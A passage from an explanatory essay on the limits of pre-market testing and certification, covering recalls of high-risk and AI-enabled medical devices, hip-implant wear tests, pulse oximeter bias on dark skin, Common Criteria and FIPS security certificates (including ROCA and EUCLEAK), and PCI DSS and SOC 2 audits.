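Premarket approval also leaves some things untested. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had had serious recalls, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, but the main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months,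 which is too short to reveal a fault that takes two years to develop.

Most characteristics of the devices and their trials didn't predict serious recalls, but trial design did predict Class I recalls, the most serious kind. Of the devices tested without a control group, 33.3% had Class I recalls, compared with 6.3% of those tested with one. This is some evidence that stronger testing before sale helps, although the same confounding problem applies, because controlled trials may be hardest to run for the riskiest devices.

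### Early recalls of AI-enabled devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices cleared in the US, such as software that marks suspected tumours on scans, went through the 510(k) process. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of them to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls.

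Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That percentage is a share of recalls, and 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year.

Lee and colleagues also checked the FDA's public summaries for clinical validation, meaning a test on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told Healthcare Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls".

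The data don't establish that much. Being made by a publicly traded company was a stronger predictor, with 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Or these companies may sell more units, giving more users the chance to notice a fault. The analysis didn't adjust for sales.

The main follow-up so far gives weaker support. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 43 (4.8%) were recalled. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those where this information was missing. After adjustment, devices with missing information had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% credible interval (0.84 to 3.52) included no difference.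 Ren and colleagues count this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

Hardware may explain part of the raw gap, since products that combine software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software. But the statistical model may understate the value of clinical studies. It is designed to pull small effects towards zero, and it adjusts for problems reported after sale, even though poor validation may lead to recalls through those same problems.

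Both studies start from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, so they overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. The number of patients in clinical trials was the most informative variable in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a 2026 tool for predicting recalls, but its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' data. Missing validation seems a reasonable warning sign, but it is still unknown how many recalls better validation would prevent.

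### What a recall shows about an untested property

Companies recall products for many reasons, so a recall rate doesn't measure how often devices fail on untested properties. Dhawan and colleagues found recalls for 5,355 of 48,376 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023 (11.1%). In one of their examples, a company recalled two laser units because the label lacked a "DANGER" symbol. In another, a different company recalled 287,892 sutures because a packaging machine had made holes in the wrapping. The holes could have caused infections, but they arose in production, so comparing designs would not have caught them.

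Other cases on the list look much more like untested properties. A putty for stopping bleeding from bone could catch fire during use if it touched an electrical surgical tool. Textured tissue expanders, which stretch the skin before reconstruction, were linked to a rare lymphoma, and their recall covered about four million units. But one would still need the original test reports to know whether the maker had not tested for the hazard or had tested for it and missed it.

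Recalls for faulty design are the most informative, because the fault was probably there when the FDA reviewed the device. Physician's Weekly reports that See and colleagues studied 157 cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls and found that design was the most common cause but accounted for only 31.4% of recalls.

Recall counts also miss a good deal of harm. Dubin and colleagues cite Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant that raised major safety concerns and that Bayer withdrew from sale without a formal recall. Morcellators, surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body, could spread cancerous cells, but nobody recalled them either. The recall system depends on people reporting problems, so a faulty device that few hospitals use may never be noticed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also found weaknesses in how the FDA oversees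 recalls, and its *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) calls on the agency to address them.

A recall's class is also an unreliable guide to how much harm a device did. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR hip implant and a surgical stapler in the same year. The stapler had a Class I recall and the implant only a Class II recall, yet Dubin and colleagues judge that the implant did far more harm to public health.

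## Medical bench tests that left out real conditions of use

Recall records seldom show whether a device failed on something nobody had tested. The evidence is better for metal-on-metal hips and pulse oximeters, because researchers later measured what the standard tests had left out. The hip test omitted a common way the joint bears load. The oximeter test let makers include very few people with dark skin, and it averaged the errors in those people's readings with everyone else's.

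### The standard walking test for hips

An artificial hip has a ball, called the head, that turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. For decades, most had a metal head and a plastic cup. Particles from the worn plastic can make the surrounding bone waste away. In the 1990s this problem revived interest in hips with both parts made of cobalt-chromium alloy, as Fisher, Al Hajjar and colleagues (2012) recount in *Simulation and measurement of wear in metal-on-metal bearings in vitro*. Makers first used heads of 28 to 36 mm, then larger ones that were expected to improve movement and stability.

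Laboratories test hip implants for wear mainly under the international standard ISO 14242-1. *Effects of Physiological Loading from Patient-Derived Activities of Daily Living* (Clegg, Perry and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. A simulator performs one step per second, swinging the joint in smooth curves while pressing the head and cup together with a force that peaks twice per step. The cup sits at 30 degrees, and diluted calf serum stands in for joint fluid. Clegg and colleagues ran 5 million cycles, which takes about 58 days without a break, and weighed the parts every half million cycles to measure how much material had worn away.

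The test simulates favorable conditions. According to Jennings, Al-Hajjar and colleagues (2012), in *Enhancing the safety and reliability of joint replacement implants*, it assumes that the patient has average weight and anatomy and only ever walks, that the surgeon has placed both parts correctly, and that the implant doesn't degrade. By their figures, an active patient takes at least 12.5 million steps in ten years, so 5 million cycles represent at most four years of use for that patient.

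This narrow test was still useful. For ordinary plastic cups, average wear in the simulator matched average wear in patients. The test also showed that a tougher plastic, cross-linked polyethylene, wore about a fifth as fast, and clinical studies later confirmed that it wears less. But some hips in patients wear up to 100 times as fast as the average, and Jennings and colleagues found that the walking test didn't reproduce these outliers. Metal-on-metal hips did much better than plastic in the test, losing less than 1 cubic millimetre per million cycles.

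### What happens at the rim of the cup

In a well-placed hip implant, the head presses against the inside of the cup, and proteins from the joint fluid form a thin layer that protects the metal. Edge loading occurs when the head presses on the cup's rim instead. The contact area shrinks, the stress rises and the protective layer breaks down. The rim then wears a stripe into the head.

A cup that the surgeon has set too steeply can cause edge loading, and the angle will show on an X-ray. A slight mismatch between the centres of the head and the cup can also cause it, and may come from slack tissue, a stem that has sunk into the bone or a small error in placement. In the simulator, the head shifts sideways as the leg swings forward, then hits the rim when the heel comes down. A shift of less than half a millimetre is enough, and that is too small to see on an X-ray.

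Al-Hajjar, Fisher and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal*, tested two faults, a steep cup and sideways movement of the cup, separately and together. They used six hips with 28 mm heads and six with 36 mm heads. They set half the cups at the equivalent of 45 degrees in a patient and half at 65 degrees. The simulator applied a peak force of 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg, bent the joint between 15 degrees backwards and 30 degrees forwards, and twisted it 10 degrees each way. The researchers ran 3 million cycles of normal walking, then another 3 million in which the cup moved about half a millimetre sideways during each step.

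The table gives the average wear in cubic millimetres per million cycles.

| Condition | 28 mm head | 36 mm head |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking, standard cup angle | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Steep cup only | 2.65 | 0.37 |
| Separation only | 4.62 | 5.47 |
| Steep cup and separation | 4.44 | 4.14 |

For the 36 mm hips, separation at the standard angle raised wear almost 16-fold, while a steeper cup alone made no difference. With the steeper cup, the contact area moved towards the rim but didn't reach it. A laboratory that made the test harder only by tilting the cup would have wrongly concluded that this hip tolerated bad placement.

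In the standard test, larger heads wore about a third as fast as smaller ones, but this advantage disappeared with separation. Anyone who chose a larger head for its low wear was therefore relying on the head staying clear of the rim.

The extra wear is large enough to matter to patients. Jennings and colleagues associate wear rates above 1 cubic millimetre per million cycles with metal levels that may provoke harmful reactions in the body. The 36 mm hips wore well below that rate in normal walking and well above it with separation.

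Each average comes from only three hips, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the effect is large, and it also appeared in a different design. Fisher and colleagues report tests of a 39 mm resurfacing hip, which caps the patient's thigh bone and has a cup shallower than a hemisphere. Separation raised its wear more than 50-fold, to 9.5 cubic millimetres per million cycles. In this design, a steep cup alone raised wear more than 20-fold.

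### How much of the clinical failure this explains

Large metal-on-metal hips failed more often than expected, both as resurfacings and as total replacements with a stem in the thigh bone. One was DePuy's ASR, which the company recalled in 2010. Revision rates, which measure how often surgeons have to operate again on an implant, can show that a design is failing, but Fisher and colleagues point out that people reporting these rates can only speculate about what caused the high wear. The simulator studies identify a plausible cause for part of the failure.

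Edge loading occurs in patients. Al-Hajjar and colleagues cite an examination of 240 metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had removed, which found edge loading in 67% of the resurfacings and 57% of the hips with stems. Another study linked edge loading with pseudotumours, the abnormal masses of tissue that can form around these hips. Surgeons mostly remove implants that have gone wrong, so edge loading is probably less common among hips still in use. But moving X-ray studies have shown heads separating from cups in patients.

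Edge loading explains high wear between the head and the cup, but not the damage where the head joins the stem. Makers put large metal heads on stems designed for small ones, and the greater forces can make that joint move slightly, wear and corrode. Fisher and colleagues deliberately left this problem out of their review. For stemmed hips, a walking test with edge loading would have caught one cause of failure but might have missed another. These experiments also can't show what share of the ASR's failures came from edge loading. Al-Hajjar and colleagues tested hips custom-made by a different company, Corin.

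Fisher and a co-author also had a conflict of interest because they were paid consultants to DePuy, and Fisher and the University of Leeds received royalties from the company. Attributing wear to badly positioned implants may suit a manufacturer, since it can shift blame towards surgeons. But the results don't really clear manufacturers of blame. Fisher and colleagues expect the centres to be out of line by a millimetre or more in some patients, so a hip that wears quickly after a shift of half a millimetre has little tolerance for ordinary surgery. Ceramic hips of the same size as the smaller metal ones wore about 40 times more slowly under the same separation.

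By 2000, researchers studying ceramic hips had reproduced stripe wear by separating the head from the cup. In 2004, a study of 28 mm metal hips found that separation raised wear sixfold. Early simulator tests of metal resurfacings nevertheless mostly used normal walking and correctly placed parts. Makers could have learned about the effect of separation from the scientific literature by 2004 at the latest, and a careful maker could have added it to its tests without waiting for the standard to change.

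### A harder hip test and its own omissions

The standards bodies later added ISO 14242-4, which covers edge loading and steeply angled cups. Clegg and colleagues argue that the standard still leaves out much of what patients do each day. They tested three metal-on-plastic hips in a simulator, using movements that another team had recorded from patients with hip replacements. Jogging raised wear from 15.2 to 28.7 cubic millimetres per million cycles, although the jogging pattern came from only four patients. Going downstairs caused about twice as much wear as going up, but by then a leak had left only two hips in the test, and the difference was not statistically significant.

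Changing the artificial joint fluid had an even larger effect. When Clegg and colleagues raised its protein content from 17 to 30 grams per litre, the level the standard now requires, wear fell by more than 60%. So a laboratory could test the same hip with the same walking cycle and get a much better or worse result depending on the fluid.

Adding every activity would make the test very long, and some matter more than others. Jennings and colleagues note that climbing stairs, squatting and rising from a chair may make up less than a tenth of a hip's cycles, while a badly placed cup can cause extra wear at every step. That seems a good reason to have added edge loading first.

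### How an average error hides a group of users

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, so it can affect the reading.

Laboratories test oximeters on healthy volunteers, lowering the oxygen they breathe until their blood oxygen saturation falls in steps to about 70%. According to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*, staff wait at each step for 30 to 60 seconds of stable readings, then draw blood from an artery and compare its saturation with the device's reading. They may warm the volunteers' hands to improve blood flow, but seriously ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which can make errors related to skin tone worse.

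The pass mark depends on the root mean square error. The laboratory subtracts the true saturation from each reading, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root:

error = √[ Σ(reading − true value)² / number of readings ]

Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it also removes their direction, so a reading three points too high counts the same as one three points too low. For a patient, though, a reading that is too high can hide a dangerous lack of oxygen, while one that is too low causes a false alarm.

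The average also includes all participants. The 2017 ISO standard requires only ten people and sets no conditions on their skin tone. The FDA has advised makers to include at least two participants with dark skin.

Suppose a pulse oximeter has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points in everyone, and also reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin. In a test of eight people with light skin and two with dark skin, its root-mean-square error would be about 2.1 points, within the FDA's limit of 3. Even if all ten had dark skin, the error would be only 2.5. Suppose also that patients stay at home if the device reads above 94%. If the errors follow a normal curve, then among patients whose true saturation is 92%, about 16% of those with light skin and 40% of those with dark skin would stay at home because of a falsely high reading.

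### Missed low oxygen in patients with dark skin

The problem gained wide attention in 2020, when a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that oximeters missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA followed with a public warning in 2021. Because race is only a rough guide to skin tone, later researchers measured skin tone directly.

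Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that England's National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They compared the devices' readings with blood samples from 903 intensive care patients and measured skin tone with an optical instrument. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin at the same true oxygen saturation.

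These small differences had large effects near the point where a patient should seek help. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the model. The gap between light and dark skin for individual models ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points.

The root mean square error showed no clear pattern by skin tone. Random error accounted for most of it, and the direction of the bias changed with oxygen level. All five models read too low at high saturations, so their higher readings on dark skin were sometimes more accurate. Patients with dark skin also had fewer false alarms. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the view that oximeters work worse on dark skin in every respect. However, the oximeters are more likely to miss low oxygen in patients with dark skin, the failure that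 home monitoring was supposed to prevent.

Intensive care patients aren't typical home users, and poor circulation may have worsened the errors. Only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less. The results also cover five cheap models, not hospital bedside oximeters.

### Thirty-four oximeters under four sets of criteria

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) gives a broader picture. Its researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults in the laboratory and applied both the current rules and the rules they expected ISO and the FDA to adopt. With groups of 24 participants, the results were:

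| Criteria | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| 2017 ISO standard: error of 4% or less | 28 of 34 |
| 2013 FDA guidance: error of 3% or less | 22 of 34 |
| Anticipated ISO standard, with a limit on differences by skin tone | 21 of 34 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria, with a limit on differences by skin tone | 1 of 34 |

The last figure probably makes the oximeters look worse than they are. In its draft, the FDA recommends at least 150 participants and asks makers to show statistically that a device is within the limits. With only 24 people, a good device can fail because the estimate is too uncertain. More of the 34 devices passed when the researchers used larger groups.

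Whether a device passed could also depend on who was tested. When the researchers simulated tests with different selections of people, 18 of the 34 oximeters could either pass or fail, so for more than half of them a pass was partly luck. If a device has an even chance of passing with any one group, a maker that tries three groups has an 87.5% chance of at least one pass. The successful report would look the same as one for a device that passed easily the first time.

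Only 11 of the 34 oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin across the full range of saturations. Other tests also suggest that the problem varies by device. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, nine of the 11 models did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest, and five exceeded the FDA's error limit. By contrast, *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pools nine studies of a single device and finds a difference of 0.28 points at the lowest saturations and no significant difference at higher saturations.

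This variation is a strong argument for testing each model on enough people with dark skin. Doctors can't apply one correction for pigment to all readings, because a correction that suits one oximeter would make another less accurate.

### New criteria that are still not final

FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) addresses most of these weaknesses. It recommends testing at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin tone groups, and collecting at least 3,000 oximeter readings paired with blood measurements. Makers would enrol participants in the order they became available and include all of them in the analysis, which would leave less room to pick a favourable group.

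The overall error would still have to be below 3%. The difference in average bias between skin tone groups would have to be less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85% and less than 3.5 points at saturations from 70% to 85%.

Martin and colleagues think the limit of 1.5 points may be too generous. It is at the upper end of the differences in their own study, and those differences came with large gaps in how often devices missed low oxygen. The draft is a little stricter than a simple 1.5-point cutoff, because a maker has to show with 95% confidence that the difference is under the limit. A device with a true difference of 1.5 points would usually fail, but one with a difference of 0.6 points might well pass and still miss low oxygen more often in patients with dark skin.

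By contrast, RAPS reports that MDMA, a trade group for device makers, asked the FDA to withdraw the draft. MDMA argued that many of the recommendations lacked a scientific or statistical rationale and departed from the ISO revision that the FDA and companies had been working on together. A single international test would be cheaper for makers, but the retest of 34 oximeters suggests that the two approaches would give very different results.

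The ISO revision was still under way in January 2026, according to Martin and colleagues. In October 2026 the FDA listed the final oximeter guidance among its second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which it publishes if resources permit, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Until the FDA finalises the draft, the 2013 guidance remains in place for makers seeking clearance by comparison with an earlier device.

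Even a final version would be a recommendation. A study of FDA clearance summaries, described in Sleep Review, found that only 25% of those since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. Some makers may have tested on a range of skin tones without saying so, but buyers could not tell from the summary.

Pulse oximeter makers have started to compete on accuracy across skin tones. Philips obtained clearance in 2026 for a new finger sensor with a reported error of 1.6%, and says that its accuracy varies by less than half a percentage point between light and dark skin. Medtronic says that its updated system does better than the FDA's draft guidance requires across all skin tones. The draft didn't prompt all of this work, since Philips told MedTech Dive that its improvements were under way before the FDA published it.

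## Security certificates that cover only part of a product

Under the Common Criteria, the scheme behind the Italian backup certificate, a vendor writes the document that specifies what the evaluators check. This gives it more influence over the test than makers of hip implants and oximeters have, since they test their products against standards that other people wrote.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

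In that document, called the security target, the vendor describes the product, its security functions and how thorough the evaluation should be. The vendor also defines the target of evaluation, which can be a whole product or a small part of one.

The security target also lists assumptions about how customers will use the product, for example that it stands in a locked room or that its administrators are honest. Evaluators accept these assumptions and don't test the attacks they rule out. Some assumptions are unavoidable, since little software can withstand a dishonest administrator, but others exclude attacks that customers would worry about. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) cite a certified network camera. According to its certification report, attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the evaluators probably never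 tested its network connection. Janovsky and colleagues also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors define the security target narrowly to leave evaluators less to attack.

A protection profile limits this freedom. It is a published set of requirements for one type of product, such as smartcards or operating systems. Buyers can compare products that meet the same profile.

The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how closely the evaluators examined a product, not how much protection it offers. Jonathan Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, imagines a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black. A program that reliably paints it red could earn EAL4 and still be useless to them.

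As in the Italian case, a laboratory that the vendor pays then checks the product and its documents against the security target, and a national body issues the certificate. Janovsky and colleagues say this costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or years. The security target and a summary report are public, but laboratories often keep their methods and detailed results confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

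### A Windows certificate that assumed friendly users

Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. Microsoft (2002) presented the certificate as a milestone in its commitment to give customers "a secure platform for Trustworthy Computing".

The evaluation used the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which is meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The NSA says the profile is not meant for defending against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded people. The profile also assumes that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security rules. This excludes the internet, where most Windows users would probably have encountered an attacker.

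*Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the US certification body NIAP, calls the environment "relatively benign" because all users are authorised to see the kind of information on the system, but warns that some may try to get around its controls. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that an office worker can't open a colleague's salary file, but hardly any evidence that the system is protected against a malicious attachment emailed by a stranger.

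Shapiro bluntly told buyers that the certificate meant they should keep the system off the internet, avoid email and install software only from developers they trusted completely. Shapiro went too far, though, in dismissing EAL4 as paperwork that revealed nothing about the software's quality. According to NIAP, the laboratory installed Windows in five configurations, ran Microsoft's full automated test suite on each, and added its own tests where Microsoft's seemed inadequate.

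Shapiro concedes that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, so Microsoft could not have chosen a much better one. The assumptions were public, and NIAP stated that its report was not an endorsement. But a customer who read only Microsoft's announcement had little reason to suspect that the evaluation did not cover attacks by hostile outsiders.

### Encrypted drives that opened without the password

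FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme with a Canadian agency. Federal agencies that encrypt data must use validated modules. The standard itself sets the security requirements, so vendors have less freedom than under the Common Criteria, but they still propose the boundary between the module and the rest of the product.

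That boundary mattered for encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston. In December 2009 the German security company SySS reported that it could read the drives without the password. Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) reported that at least three of the affected models had FIPS 140-2 certificates. The encryption was strong, but the drives relied on a program on the user's computer to check the password, and the message that unlocked a drive didn't depend on the password.

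NIST's initial analysis found the weakness in this program, not in the module NIST had certified. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that Verbatim made the same point. Both were apparently right, but a hospital that lost one of these drives could still have had its patient records exposed. SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates, and Kingston recalled several of its drives. When Nextgov published its article, NIST had not revoked the certificates.

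In *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) blames marketing departments for encouraging customers to equate conformity with security. He says the certificate meant only that a drive used certain good algorithms and had some protection against tampering.

The choice of boundary seems at least as much to blame. Someone who steals an encrypted drive mainly has to get past the password check, and the validation did not cover the program that performed that check. As with the optional passwords in EN 18031, good protection elsewhere didn't help once a stranger could get in.

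### How many certified products have known vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active, to measure how often certified products turn out to have flaws. Their software compared each product's vendor, name and version with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws and the products they affect.

| Certificates counted | Number | With a known vulnerability |
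|---|---|---|
| All | 5,356 | 362 (6.8%) |
| Those matched to a product record in the database | 684 | 362 (52.9%) |

The first percentage is almost certainly too low. The software could find vulnerabilities only in products that it had matched, so the other 4,672 count as having none, even if they had some. The database is also incomplete. Smartcards make up about a third of certified products, but their makers seldom report flaws there. The researchers found vulnerabilities for only 23 smartcard certificates, so they left smartcards out of most of their further analysis.

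The second percentage is too high as an estimate for certified products in general. The database's curators use product records to show which products a vulnerability affects, so a product with no reported flaws is less likely to have a record.

There are smaller errors too. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct. The software also counts flaws in parts of a product outside the target of evaluation. The true share probably lies between 7% and 53%, and these data can't narrow it much further.

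About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. Evaluators couldn't have looked these up, though they might have found some by testing. The other 41% were already public. The certified version may have included fixes for them, but vendors generally don't publish whether it did.

A product's assurance level had almost no relation to the number of vulnerabilities found in it. The correlation was −0.02, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means that higher levels always go with fewer vulnerabilities. Products at higher levels did tend to have less serious vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28 between level and average severity. The thoroughness of vulnerability assessment, one component of the level, correlated slightly more strongly with severity, at −0.34.

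Janovsky and colleagues call correlations of this size strong, although "modest" seems fairer. The correlations are still some evidence that stricter evaluation helps prevent the worst flaws. But vendors choose which evaluation level to aim for, so products at high levels may be simpler, or come from companies that would have taken more care anyway.

### Flaws that evaluators missed inside the certified scope

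These counts mix two kinds of failure. The USB drives were a scope failure, because the weakness lay in something the validation had left out. In other cases the flaw was inside the target of evaluation, but the evaluators didn't find it. A careful buyer can anticipate a scope failure by checking what the security target leaves out, but reading it won't reveal a flaw the evaluators missed. A wider scope doesn't solve that problem either, and could make it worse if the laboratory has to cover more of the product in the same number of hours.

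ROCA, a vulnerability made public in October 2017, is a clear case of a missed flaw. It affected chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that generated keys for RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data. Each RSA key pair has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the owner keeps secret and uses to sign documents or read encrypted messages.

The chips' software generated keys with a hidden regularity. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) showed in *ROCA* that an attacker could use it to calculate a private key from the public one, without physical access to the chip. They estimated that this would cost $20,000 to $40,000 per key for one common key length, so an attacker would have had to choose victims carefully.

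The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 validation and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. Key generation had not simply been overlooked, since certificates for some of the affected chips list the RSA software by version number. Nemec and colleagues found the flaw by looking for statistical patterns in a large number of smartcard keys, without taking a chip apart or reverse-engineering its software.

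In a presentation the following month, Arne Ansper (2017) asked how such a flaw could slip through certification, and answered that certification doesn't establish that a product is secure against known and unknown threats.

### Estonia's identity cards

ROCA affected Estonia more than most countries because Estonians use identity cards to log in and sign documents online. About 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population, had the flaw. It could theoretically have let someone impersonate a cardholder, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018).

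Certification records gave the authorities too little help in identifying the products at risk. Infineon had known about the flaw since February 2017. In June, an Austrian provider sent EU governments a warning that named two certified products. Estonia's card was not one of them. Its chip had a different certificate but used the same faulty software. Janovsky and colleagues later found more than a hundred certificates linked to the two named products, but not the one for Estonia's chip. They could reach that one only by starting from the shared software.

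The Estonian government finally learned of the problem from the researchers on 30 August. From 3 November, it suspended the digital certificates that let people use their cards online, on 760,000 cards. These are separate from the chips' Common Criteria certificates. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that cardholders could renew the suspended certificates from a home computer, and that about 330,000 cards had the update a month later. The authority credits the recovery partly to the cards' other cryptographic software, without which the effects would have been much worse.

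A flaw can spread this widely because evaluators build on one another's work. For a passport or bank card, a laboratory usually evaluates the chip first, and the evaluators of the finished product rely on that result. This avoids repeated work, but any flaw the first laboratory missed can pass into every product built on the chip, much as a fault can pass from a predicate device to its successors. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, identify just a dozen components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely. Matyas and Svenda (2026), in *sec-certs*, count more than 50 certified products that ROCA affected, and estimate that a cryptographic flaw in one of the most widely used components would reach about 70% of the products that depend on it.

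### About 80 evaluations of the same software

The EUCLEAK vulnerability affected Infineon chips, including those in the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to websites. On these chips, the time taken by one step in creating a digital signature varied slightly with secret values. Someone who measured the chip's electromagnetic signals could work out the private key and clone the device.

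Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The attack requires physical possession of the device, but it is still in scope because chips of this type are supposed to protect their secrets even in an attacker's hands.

If each of the eighty evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would be under 2% (0.95⁸⁰). Either the chance was much smaller or the evaluations were far from independent, and both are plausible. Many were repeat evaluations of the same chips with newer software, and Roche's list includes one pair of chip versions that had seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. If the laboratories relied on earlier results or looked for the same known attacks, the later evaluations would have added little to the chance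 of finding the flaw.

Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the calculation, which a previous paper had described as considered safe. That partly excuses the evaluators, but they had access to the source code, while Roche had to reconstruct the method from the chip's signals in a project that took two years, with long pauses.

The chips are still a reasonable choice. The attack requires a few minutes with the device, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. Roche advises people to keep using an affected YubiKey, because logging in without one would leave them more exposed to phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their login details. Cases such as ROCA and EUCLEAK show that evaluators miss serious flaws. They don't show what share evaluators miss, because there is no public count of the flaws that laboratories find and vendors fix before a certificate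 is issued.

### Why a security patch can take a product out of its certified state

A certificate covers only one version of a product, so when a vendor fixes a flaw, customers must choose between the fix and the certified version. The Windows 2000 certificate covered Service Pack 3 plus one specific hotfix, so a customer who wanted to keep the certified version had to refuse the next security fix and keep a known weakness. Installing the fix was surely better for most customers, but an organisation whose contract required a certified configuration might not have been free to install it.

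The rule has a reasonable basis, because a patch can fail to fix the problem or introduce a new one. When Infineon had a fix for EUCLEAK, it offered Roche a patched chip to test. Roche declined because it would be hard to confirm the fix without the source code, and left that to the evaluation laboratory. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's certification body later issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software.

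A maintenance update keeps a product certified after minor changes. The vendor analyses the effect of the changes instead of paying for a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products in which someone had found a vulnerability since certification. One vendor apparently left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another update, three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a vulnerability fell outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

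Certificates also seem to rarely end early because of a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two of them covered products with a known vulnerability.

Evaluators can also assess how a vendor handles flaws after sale, as they did for Windows 2000. This seems a sensible response to the patching problem because it gives buyers some evidence about future versions. Janovsky and colleagues found no sign that products rated higher for flaw handling had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. But vendors that handle flaw reports well may also publish more of them, which would make their products look worse in the database.

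## Checklist audits of organisations

A certificate for one version of a program is of little use to customers of an online service, because the provider may change its software every day. Business customers usually ask for an audit of the provider's security practices instead.

### What the auditors look at

Visa, Mastercard and other card brands formed a council that publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Its 12 main requirements apply to every company that handles card data and cover subjects such as network security, access control and staff policies. Rahaman, Wang and Yao explain in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) that a shop must show its bank that it complies to keep the account it uses to take card payments.

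A shop with more than six million card transactions a year needs an on-site audit, in which an approved assessor inspects network settings and software patches and interviews employees. Most online shops are far smaller and only have to fill in a questionnaire about themselves and pass a remote security scan every three months. The longest questionnaire has 340 questions, of which 271 concern company policies and features of the shop's software that no outsider can verify automatically. A scanner can check only 31 of the other 69.

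SOC 2, created by the American accountants' institute AICPA, leaves more to the company, which describes its own system and lists its security controls. An independent accountant then tests them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, often three months to a year. Vendors often advertise "SOC 2 compliance", but the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the word "compliance".

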